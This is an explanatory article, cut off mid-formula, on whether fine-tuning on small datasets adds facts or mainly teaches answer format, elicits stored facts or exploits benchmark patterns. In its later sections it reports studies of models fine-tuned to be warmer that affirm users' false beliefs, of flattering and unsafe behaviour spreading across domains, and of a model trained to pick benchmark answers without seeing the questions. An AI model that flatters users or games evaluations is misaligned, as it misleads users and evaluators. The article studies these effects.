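# Whether instruction tuning on a small dataset teaches the facts needed to answer unseen benchmark questions

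## Background: fine-tuning, benchmarks and what it means for a model to know a fact

Instruction tuning is the further training of a language model on instructions or questions paired with good responses. Developers use it to make a model answer a prompt rather than merely continue the text. A model trained this way on a small dataset, from a few dozen to a few thousand question-answer pairs, often scores higher on test questions that were not in the dataset. The model may have learned facts it lacked, but the gain can also be explained without any new facts. Which explanation is correct matters to anyone who hopes to add knowledge to a model by fine-tuning it, or who treats a benchmark score as a measure of what a model knows.

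### From base model to fine-tuned model

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining. The developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it more accurately predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large text corpus. This process also stores facts in the weights, because a model that has stored the name of a country's capital predicts text about that country better. The result of pretraining is called the base model. When given a question, it may continue with a second question instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common in its corpus.

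Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example inputs paired with the outputs the model should give, and instruction tuning is the form of it in which the inputs are instructions or questions. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *KnowTuning*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, for a question $q$ with answer $a$ as:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{|a|} \log P(a_j \mid a_{<j},\, q)$$

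Here $a_j$ is the $j$-th token of the correct answer, $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $a_{<j}$ is the sequence of answer tokens before position $j$. $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, given the question and those earlier tokens. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0, so the minus sign turns it into a penalty that grows as the correct token's probability falls. The sum covers only the answer tokens, so the model is not penalized for failing to predict the question.

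Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Toledo District?", the answer is "Punta Gorda", and each word of the answer is one token. If the model gives "Punta" a probability of 0.05 and then gives "Gorda" 0.90, the loss is 3.00 + 0.11, or about 3.1 (with natural logarithms). If training raises the two probabilities to 0.60 and 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.56.

The formula has no separate terms for an answer's content and its form. The loss on "Punta Gorda" falls if the model becomes more likely to reply with just a place name, and it also falls if the model associates this town more strongly with this district. This causes much of the difficulty in interpreting a gain. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) describes content and form as intertwined signals. A factual training example teaches a model how to answer and also requires it to state certain facts,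 whether or not the base model has them.

### Closed-book questions, benchmarks and splits

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Factual knowledge is usually tested with closed-book question answering, in which the model must answer from its weights alone, with no documents supplied. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) introduced the term in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. They fine-tuned T5, a Google model that came in several sizes, on trivia and web-search questions. On the test set of TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1 with 220 million parameters to 50.1 with 11 billion. Accuracy on held-out questions typically levelled off after a few hundred of the 20,000 training steps.

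Roberts and colleagues scored answers by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to a listed answer once capitals, articles and punctuation are removed. They read 150 answers that this rule had marked wrong and found that only 62% were really wrong. Twenty differed from the listed answer only in phrasing. For example, the model had named an actress as "katherine kiernan maria mulgrew" where the list had "kate mulgrew". Another twenty were valid answers missing from the list, and the remaining seventeen were responses to questions that had no answer without further context. A model that only learns to phrase its answers as the benchmark does will therefore score higher under exact match.

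Researchers divide their questions into a training set, a smaller validation or development set for deciding when to stop training, and a test set for the final measurement. An unseen item is a test question that is not in the training set, although a very similar question may be. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, took more care than most to deal with this overlap. They used EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns Wikidata entries into questions of fixed form such as "Where was [E] born?", and found that some people appeared in more than one form of question. For example, one question asked what work Bruce Smith did and another asked where he was born. They removed the overlapping examples, about 2% of the training questions. They also set aside whole types of question for a second test, and discarded five of these types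 as too close to the training data. One was "Where did [E] die?", which may draw on the same knowledge as "Where was [E] born?".

### Measuring what a base model knows

To claim that fine-tuning taught a model a fact, researchers must show that the base model lacked it. They cannot determine this directly from the weights, so they ask the base model the question many times and count the correct answers.

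Gekhman and colleagues call their procedure SliCK, for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. Each prompt opens with four solved examples of the same type of question, to show the base model what an answer looks like, and ends with the question under test. The procedure uses ten such prompts, each with different, randomly drawn examples. For every prompt, the model generates one greedy answer, taking the most probable token at each step, and 16 answers sampled randomly at a temperature of 0.5, which still favours the likelier tokens. That makes 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question. An answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the reference answer, and SliCK uses the results to place the question in one of four categories.

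| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example question and correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | some correct, some wrong | any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
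| Unknown | none correct | none correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The first three categories make up the known facts. For PaLM 2-S, the mid-sized Google model in the study, the split over EntityQuestions was 24% HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) applied SliCK to the open models Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, but kept only the HighlyKnown and Unknown questions for their main experiments. The section on learning new facts covers how training on each category affects a model.

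Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering*, object that answers to prompts with solved examples depend heavily on which examples the prompt contains. They drop the examples and have the base model do what pretraining prepared it for, which is to complete sentences. For each type of fact they wrote 21 sentence templates that break off just before the answer. The model completes each one ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and a completion counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in it. The score is the fraction of correct completions:

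$$R = \frac{\text{completions that contain the answer}}{21 \times 10}$$

Facts with a score of exactly 0 form the lowest of five memory levels, and the other four each cover a quarter of the range from 0 to 1. Ye and colleagues use these levels to study which training data best helps a model recall the facts it has stored.

Both procedures can be applied to the Toledo District question. Toledo is a district of Belize, whose national capital is Belmopan. Under SliCK, PaLM 2-S's greedy answer was "Belmopan" after some sets of examples and the correct "Punta Gorda" after others, which makes the fact MaybeKnown regardless of the sampled answers. If all ten greedy answers had been "Belmopan", the fact would have been WeaklyKnown with at least one "Punta Gorda" among the 160 sampled answers, and Unknown with none.

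For the template score, the model would complete "The capital of Toledo District is", "Toledo District is governed from", "The political heart of Toledo District beats in" and 18 more. If "Punta Gorda" appeared in 42 of the 210 completions, the score would be 0.20, in the lowest quarter above zero. That is compatible with the MaybeKnown result, but MaybeKnown covers both a model that is right after one of the ten prompts and a model that is right after nine, which the template score would probably distinguish. The templates also add noise, because a model may reasonably complete the "political heart" sentence with something other than a town, and the score counts that as a failure to remember.

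Both measures count a fact as known if the model answers correctly even once in 170 or 210 attempts, so a lucky guess can be enough. In the training questions of Gekhman and colleagues, fewer than 5% of those asking which country a place is in were classified as Unknown, against 53% of those asking where a person was born. PaLM 2-S may well have stored more about countries, but there are also few countries to choose from, so at least one of 170 attempts could easily be right by chance.

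A long response may contain dozens of facts, so Becker and colleagues break each training response into separate claims. They have another model write five questions about each claim, then sample two answers to each question from the base model. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. By this test, Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, knew 79% of the factual claims in a widely used instruction dataset.

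### Stored facts that a model never produces

Sampling can also make a fact seem absent when the weights contain it, partly because the model may rarely produce the right answer. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the right answer on each try, 160 independent samples will all miss it about 85% of the time.

Even a large number of samples can miss a fact that a model holds some trace of. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also trained a simple classifier to use a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.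 When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Google's Gemma 2 9B gave a probability of 0.76 to "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. It never generated the listed answer, "Volvo Buses", but the classifier ranked that answer first. Recognising a supplied answer is easier than producing it, so the 9% shows that the weights hold some trace of these facts, and perhaps not much more. A fact classed as "Unknown" is therefore not necessarily absent from the model.

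Much stronger models also store facts that they fail to produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. A fact counted as known only if the model could also answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions (from the band to the club where it first played, and from the club to the band). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest models, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models of this kind had encoded but could not recall directly. Developers are likely to include Wikipedia in pretraining, so obscure facts from other sources may be missing more often.

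Fine-tuning might bring out some of this hidden knowledge. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that information already in the weights predicts which facts outside the training set a model will gain. If so, a model may begin to answer an Unknown question after fine-tuning without having learned the fact from the fine-tuning data.

### What can raise a test score

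How much a training fact can help with a test question depends on how the two are related. Two facts are independent if learning one doesn't help you guess the other, as with the birthdays of two strangers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats birthdays as arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from any pattern in the data. Kaplan and colleagues use questions about the capitals of states or the languages of written works, and consider them isolated enough that learning one answer is unlikely to help with another. If the test facts are independent of the training facts, a higher score has to come from something other than those training facts.

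A base model might answer 30 of 100 test questions correctly before fine-tuning on 60 question-answer pairs, and 45 afterward. None of the 60 pairs repeats a test question word for word, and the 15 newly correct answers include the capital of Toledo District. This could have happened in five ways.

- The model learned the format or the kind of answer wanted: it used to reply with a paragraph about Belize, and now it gives a short place name that the scoring rule can match.
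- Fine-tuning elicited a stored fact, so that "Punta Gorda", which the base model gave only on some attempts, now wins out over "Belmopan".
- The model newly learned a fact from one of the 60 pairs, say about where the district's offices are, and carried it over to the question about the capital.
- There was test-train overlap, because one of the pairs asked for the chief town of Toledo District in other words.
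- The model picked up a regularity of the benchmark, for instance that the answer is never the national capital, and stopped guessing "Belmopan".

These causes can act together, and the score of 45 alone can't be used to separate them. Sorting the fifteen questions by what the base model already knew narrows the possibilities, because a gain on a known fact can be explained without new knowledge. A gain on an Unknown question is better evidence of learning, but it could also come from overlap, a lucky guess or a stored fact that sampling missed.

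## Learning the format and the kind of answer that is wanted

Fine-tuning can raise a model's exact-match score on a factual test even when fewer of its outputs contain the right answer. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA-7B on 5,000 short questions built from Wikidata entries, then tested it on 2,000 other questions that they had checked by hand. Exact-match accuracy rose from 14.65% to 28.75%, but the share of outputs that contained the right answer fell from 35.20% to 29.85%.

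### Exact match and containment

Base models tend to give long replies, and exact match scores these as wrong even when they include the right answer. Yuan and colleagues therefore added a second metric, "Contains", which accepts any output that includes a listed answer. For example, one of their questions asks in what city and state Dan Wickline was born. "Norwalk, California" passes both metrics, while "He was born in Norwalk, California, and later moved away" passes only "Contains".

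An output that passes exact match also passes containment, so the gap between the two scores is the share of outputs that add other text to the right answer. Before fine-tuning, 704 of the 2,000 outputs contained the answer and 293 matched it exactly, so 411 had extra text. Afterward, 597 contained the answer and 575 matched it exactly, so 22 had extra text. The model gave 107 fewer right answers, but its exact-match score nearly doubled because it had almost stopped adding text to its right answers.

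Containment is also biased, because a rambling output may name several places and get credit for one of them. A model that learns to be brief can therefore lose points without forgetting anything. This probably explains only a small part of the fall. In a separate run, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 2,500 questions that it already answered correctly. Its outputs became just as terse (33.00% exact match, 33.85% containment), but its containment score fell by little more than one point.

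The base model could also pick up the format without any training. When Yuan and colleagues put a single solved example in the prompt, LLaMA-7B's exact-match score rose from 14.65% to 33.25%, a higher score than it reached after fine-tuning on 5,000 questions. Containment barely changed. For MPT-7B, another base model, exact match rose from 3.45% to 28.85% while containment fell slightly, from 30.35% to 29.85%. One example about an unrelated person or place can't supply the answers to hundreds of other questions. A fair test of whether fine-tuning added facts therefore compares the fine-tuned model with a base model given a few examples in its prompt.

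A more tolerant grader also helps. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) let a model answer freely and had a second model judge whether the answer meant the same as the reference. They tested this on hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark whose answers software can check. Even a 1.7-billion-parameter grader had an agreement of 0.97 with the software, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Scores from a multiple-choice version of the same problems had an agreement of only 0.26 with the software, mostly because the model being tested picked the right option for problems it couldn't solve without seeing the options.

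### Instruction following without instruction tuning

Besides learning to answer briefly, a base model has to learn to respond to the request at all, and this too takes very little training. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, on the responses from an instruction dataset with the instructions removed, so the training data didn't show which response belonged to which request.

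The resulting models followed instructions anyway. More than 40% of the time, a judge model preferred their responses to those of a model that had received ordinary instruction tuning on the same dataset. The untuned base models won fewer than 10% of such comparisons. Hewitt and colleagues found that a base model already assigns a higher probability to a good response after the right instruction than after a random one, but assigns an even higher probability to other text, such as another question. Training on responses alone probably works because it makes that other text less likely.

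Training on a single narrow task had a similar but weaker effect. Models trained only on poems, recipes, short Python programs or grade-school mathematics began to answer general requests, and the mathematics model mostly gave a normal recipe when asked for tiramisu. Training on records of chess games did not have this effect.

Hewitt and colleagues then dropped the training and wrote three rules by hand. The rules give every possible next token a score, and the scores are turned into probabilities that multiply those of the base model:

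$$P_a(w \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; P_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $w$ is a candidate token, $x$ is the text so far and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

- The score of the token that ends the response rises steadily, by 15 points over the first 250 tokens.
- A short list of tokens gets a fixed penalty. It includes the opening angle bracket, which base models produce when they imitate formatting, and words such as "I" and "should".
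- Any token already used in the response loses 1.5 points.

The scores work as exponents, so losing 1.5 points cuts a token's weight to about 22% of what it was. By the fiftieth token, the end marker has gained 3 points, which multiplies its weight by about 20. With these rules, Llama 2 7B won about 24% of comparisons against a copy instruction-tuned on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples. The rules contain no facts about the world, so every fact in those responses came from pretraining. The judge model compared whole responses and didn't count correct facts, so the win rates can't be converted into points on a factual benchmark.

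### Training on the test task

Multiple-choice tests also require a model to match its answer to a letter. A model that knows Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District must output B if the test lists Punta Gorda as option B. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured the effect of practice at such tasks on scores. They define training on the test task as using knowledge of the test when choosing the training data, for example by adding multiple-choice questions. It doesn't require any of the actual test items, and they don't regard it as cheating.

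They evaluated 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K of grade-school mathematics problems. They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports from about that time began to describe practices such as mixing instruction data into pretraining. To compare newer and older models fairly, they fitted this regression:

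$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

$A$ is a model's accuracy and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 for four options. $C$ is the pretraining compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The first term is zero, and the model does no better than chance, until $\log C$ passes the threshold $c_e$. Above that threshold, accuracy rises by $\alpha$ for each unit of $\log C$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average lead of the newer models at equal compute. $\epsilon$ is random noise.

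The newer models' estimated lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same task-specific data and tested again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The lead shrank to 0.5 percentage points on both benchmarks, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, as expected if the newer ones had already received similar training.

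They also created the lead artificially by fine-tuning only the older models and comparing them with untouched copies. The fine-tuned models led by 0.086 on MMLU and 0.223 on GSM8K, and this lead disappeared once both groups received the same further training.

These training sets are far larger than a few thousand examples, but the effect began early. Before fine-tuning, the older models needed about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations of pretraining compute to beat chance on MMLU. After 6,400 practice questions they needed less than half of that amount, and after 64,000 they needed about 1/23 of it. Smaller models had stored enough to beat chance, but without practice their multiple-choice scores didn't reflect it.

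Newer models might instead have done well because their pretraining data contained the test questions. To examine this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two other benchmarks, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (commonsense completions). Researchers normally score both in cloze form, where the prompt doesn't list the options and the model's answer is the option whose text it gives the highest probability after the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the items in the style of MMLU, with all the options listed for the model to choose from.

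| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, cloze form | Lead, multiple-choice form | Lead, multiple-choice form after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.001 | 0.120 | 0.014 |
| HellaSwag | 0.012 | 0.114 | 0.009 |

A model that had memorised the items should have an advantage in cloze form too, since the questions and answers are the same. The lead appeared only when the model had to choose from a list, which suggests that it came from skill with the format. Consistent with this, when the researchers made the reverse change and scored MMLU in cloze form, the newer models' lead fell to 0.008.

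For MMLU, the cloze scores give good reason to think that newer models were better at multiple-choice questions but did not know more than older models trained with equal compute. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K. Six hundred thousand mathematics examples can teach a model some mathematics, so the older models may have caught up by acquiring an ability the newer ones already had, and there was no cloze test to rule this out.

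### TruthfulQA and the sceptical answer

Fine-tuning can also change which of several stored answers a model gives. The TruthfulQA benchmark (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) is useful for studying this. Its 817 questions, in 38 categories, cover topics about which some people hold false beliefs. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for humans, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Text on the internet repeats many of these misconceptions, so a model that imitates it well will repeat them too. The same text often contains the correction, so a model may have stored both answers.

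In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, on the true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 164. To see whether practice at answering questions was enough, they also trained it on equally large samples of TriviaQA and MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions. They used 83 questions about misconceptions from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, as a control benchmark, after removing those that resembled TruthfulQA. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

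| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automated judge | TruthfulQA, human raters | BIG-bench misconceptions, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| TruthfulQA, true answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Practice with question answering in general did not help, so getting better at the format can't explain the gain. New facts are also an unlikely explanation. Joshi and colleagues regard the questions as factually unrelated, since learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help with a question about climate. When they left whole groups of categories out of the training data, the model improved on those categories nearly as much as when it trained on all of them. Fine-tuning on 20% of the questions worked as well as fine-tuning on 80%. Fine-tuning on 5%, a few dozen questions, still produced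 a substantial gain, as did putting 20 examples in the prompt without any training.

Joshi and colleagues attribute the gain to a persona. Pretraining text comes from many writers, some of them reliable across many subjects, and representing reliability as a shared trait could help a model predict their text. Fine-tuning on true answers would then shift the model toward the reliable writers on every subject. As evidence, they showed that a simple classifier could use Alpaca's activations before it generated an answer to predict whether the answer would be truthful. The predictions were only moderately good, with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 65%.

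They also tested the idea by training small models from scratch on arithmetic equations attributed to different "agents". Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so the same symbol might give 5 for 3 and 2 in one agent's equations and 1 in another's. When some agents were reliable across all operators, the model extended an agent's reliability to an operator it had never seen that agent use. When each agent was reliable on a different set of operators, the model showed no such clear pattern. Classifiers could read both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever agent the equation named. At least in this setting, the model computed both answers and then chose between them, so making it truthful would only require changing the choice. In real pretraining text, writers aren't labeled and don't divide so neatly into reliable and unreliable ones.

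A simpler habit, starting answers with "No", could produce much of the same gain. As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, many TruthfulQA questions, such as "Can water be turned into wine?", presuppose something false, and "no" is often the right answer. A model that begins with "No" will usually go on to deny the misconception, whether or not it has any general representation of reliability. Learning this habit would improve a model's score in every category of TruthfulQA, because all the categories were written for the same purpose.

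The results on BIG-bench are consistent with this doubt. The gain was only 5 points, and with so few questions the margin of error on each score was more than 10 points. This may be a case of shallow generalization, although fine-tuning on deliberately wrong answers lowered the BIG-bench score sharply, to 30.7%, so changing how the model answers can at least lower its score on this benchmark.

The automated judge makes the size of the gain somewhat uncertain. It is a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings of answers, and the *TruthfulQA* paper reports that it agreed with humans 90–96% of the time on models it hadn't seen. However, its score for Alpaca was 7 points higher than the human raters' score before fine-tuning and 16 points higher after. It may have scored answers higher because they sounded like the true answers in the benchmark. The human ratings still show a gain of 26 points,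 though the researchers did the rating themselves.

### Patterns in the answer choices

Alpaca had to write its own answers in that experiment, but many other researchers use TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test, which gives a fine-tuned model further patterns to learn. In the original multiple-choice version, each question had one correct answer and several incorrect ones, some of which paraphrased each other. A question about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" offered "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana" as separate options. Only one option can be correct, so a test-taker can rule out both without knowing the song. Choosing the odd one out also worked well. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a small classifier could use such tricks to come close to the best published scores without seeing the questions.

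The benchmark's creators replied in 2025 with a new version that pairs each correct answter with a single incorrect one. They compared models on both versions and found closely matching results. Nearly all the models did better with two options than with the longer list. If the models had been using the extra options as clues, the stronger ones should have done better with the longer list, so the creators concluded that models had barely exploited the flaw. That conclusion applies to models that had not been trained on the questions, whereas fine-tuning on part of the benchmark gives a model a chance to learn the patterns.

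Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option without seeing the question, and tested it the same way on items it hadn't trained on. It reached 83% on the new two-option TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, it reached 41%, 18 points above the 23% it scored when they only prompted it with the choices.

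Some of the 83% probably reflects knowledge. TruthfulQA's answers are often complete statements, such as "No, water cannot be turned into wine", and a model can judge whether such a statement is true without seeing the question. Namjoo and colleagues isolated the part that depends on style with a classifier that received only six features of each answer, such as its length, the number of negations and the amount of hedging. In the two-option version, it separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Negation mattered most. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

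To separate style from truth, they then built a test of 131 questions about misconceptions. Its false answers have the negations, hedges and extra length, while its true answers are plain positive statements. They trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA, using language models' activations as input. Five scored below 50% on the new questions, so they more often picked the false answers, which resembled TruthfulQA's true ones. The classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B scored 26.7% on the new questions but 63.4% on ordinary factual questions. When they trained it without TruthfulQA's most revealing pairs, its score on the new questions rose to 45.0%.

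These experiments trained only the classifiers on TruthfulQA and kept the underlying language models fixed. A model trained to write answers could behave differently. A similar test with free-form answers would show how much of Alpaca's gain came from learning to answer sceptically, because a model that had only learned to deny things would fail on questions whose surprising answer is "yes".

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

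A developer can also teach a model to decline to answer. One method is to sort the training questions by what the base model knows, as described in the first section, and replace the answers to the Unknown ones with "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a small scale, the model answered fewer questions, but a larger share of its answers were right.

The effect of abstention training on a benchmark score depends on how the benchmark counts refusals. Suppose a model attempts all 100 questions and gets 40 right. After abstention training, it declines 45, attempts the other 55 and gets 36 right.

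| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 40 | 36 |
| Correct answers among those attempted | 40% | 65% |
| Wrong answers out of 100 | 60 | 19 |
| Answers that assert nothing false | 40 | 81 |

The model in this example has learned no new facts about the subjects of the questions, and it fails on four questions that it used to get right. Its score falls by 4 points on the first measure and rises by 41 on the last. TruthfulQA's main score resembles the last measure, because an answer such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful. The benchmark therefore has a separate score for informativeness, on which an evasive model would do badly. Joshi and colleagues reported only truthfulness for their fine-tuned Alpaca, so some of its gain could come from evading questions more often.

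To abstain usefully, a model must learn when its own answer is likely to be wrong. It might learn a cruder rule instead. In the data of Gekhman and colleagues, Unknown facts were far more common among birthplaces than among countries, so a model trained on such data could learn to decline questions about birthplaces and answer questions about countries. It would look well calibrated on a test with the same mixture. Comparing its refusals on known and unknown facts within one type of question would show whether it had learned the cruder rule.

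Even a change in general style can alter how often a model declines to answer. Hewitt and colleagues found that base models often produce phrases like "I don't know" simply because they are likely strings, and they penalized a handful of words partly to suppress these phrases.

### Shifts of persona

Abstention is a change that the developer intends, but fine-tuning can also change the character of a model's answers in ways that the training data do not specify. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name bird species, using 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use. The model adopted the persona of someone from the 19th century on other subjects too. If it then described the telegraph as a recent invention, a benchmark would count that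 as an error, although a list of bird names could not have removed its knowledge of later technology.

The effect depends strongly on the model. Betley and colleagues reported that it was much weaker in open models. Clarke and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, on 600 examples that used the outdated names and all began with the same user's name. After training, at most 10% of the models' answers to general questions showed the old-fashioned persona, even when the question began with that user's name.

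Shifts of this kind can lower factual scores. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on how models write, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models, including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, to be warmer toward users. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. They were also more likely to affirm a user's false beliefs, particularly when the user expressed sadness. A model that affirms a sad user's false belief may well be able to give another user the correct answer.

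How far a learned manner spreads to other subjects follows a fairly regular pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give either unsafe or flattering answers in one domain, such as medicine, and then measured the same behaviour in others, such as home repairs. The two rates approximately obeyed:

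$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

$p_{\text{trained}}$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour in the training domain, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the share in the other domain. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. With the illustrative values $\alpha = -0.3$ and $\beta = 0.6$, if half of the answers on medicine are unsafe, the formula predicts that 38% of the answers on home repairs will be unsafe too. If the share on medicine rises to 84%, the prediction for home repairs rises to 62%.

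For each pair of domains, roughly the same line fitted all five models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so changes that reduced spread generally also reduced learning in the training domain. A line fitted without one of the models predicted that model's results well for flattery but less reliably for unsafe answers. Training only the last few layers reduced the spread of unsafe behaviour but had little effect on the spread of flattery.

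Mukherjee and colleagues cite the TruthfulQA experiment as another example of behaviour that spreads beyond its training domain. They did not test truthfulness, so their formula can't be used to predict Alpaca's gain. Their results do weaken the argument that improvement on categories absent from the training data is evidence of broad new knowledge, because a change of manner can spread from one subject to another just as easily.

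## Bringing out facts already stored in pretraining

Changing how a model answers can also determine whether it states a fact already stored in its weights. Fine-tuning elicits such a fact when it gets the model to state it. To distinguish this from learning, researchers have trained models on facts that can't help with the test questions, and even on wrong answers.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

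*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) popularized the idea that fine-tuning mostly elicits what a model already has, which it called the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment, the training that turns a base model into a useful assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people. A small set of examples should then be enough for alignment.

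To test this, they fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts varied, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned model's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. The workers judged its responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer its responses to those of a copy of LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

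These ratings show that 1,000 examples can teach a model to respond well, but not where the facts in its responses came from. The raters only said which response was better, and nobody had tested LLaMA 65B on the same facts beforehand.

Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, compared models' knowledge of facts before and after tuning. Their test avoids instructions, which a base model may not follow. Instead, the prompt lists 50 pairs, such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901", and ends with a new name, such as "Einstein". The model passes if it gives the right completion a higher probability than any of 99 plausible wrong ones. They tested 20,000 facts of 50 types, and the tuned model scored lower than its base model in 12 of the 13 comparisons they list. Llama 2 70B, for example, fell from 84.6% to 73.9%. The one exception, a version of Mixtral,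 rose by 0.3 points.

Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the facts in a tuned model were already present in its base model. Some overlap is inevitable, since two models that each get three quarters of the facts right must share at least half of all the facts. The tuned models' lower scores are perhaps more informative, although they may not mean that the models had lost facts, since a model trained to hold conversations could be worse at continuing a bare list. Most of the tuned models had received far more training than a few thousand examples, and this training still did not raise their scores on this test.

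*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the hypothesis a dominant perspective and cites research in which fine-tuning changed how confidently a model responds but not where it stores facts.

### Objections to the hypothesis

The hypothesis covers both knowledge and capabilities, and most objections concern capabilities. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models of several families and sizes on tasks such as mathematics and questions that require several steps of reasoning. Performance $P$ kept rising with the number of training examples $D$, approximately as a power law:

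$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

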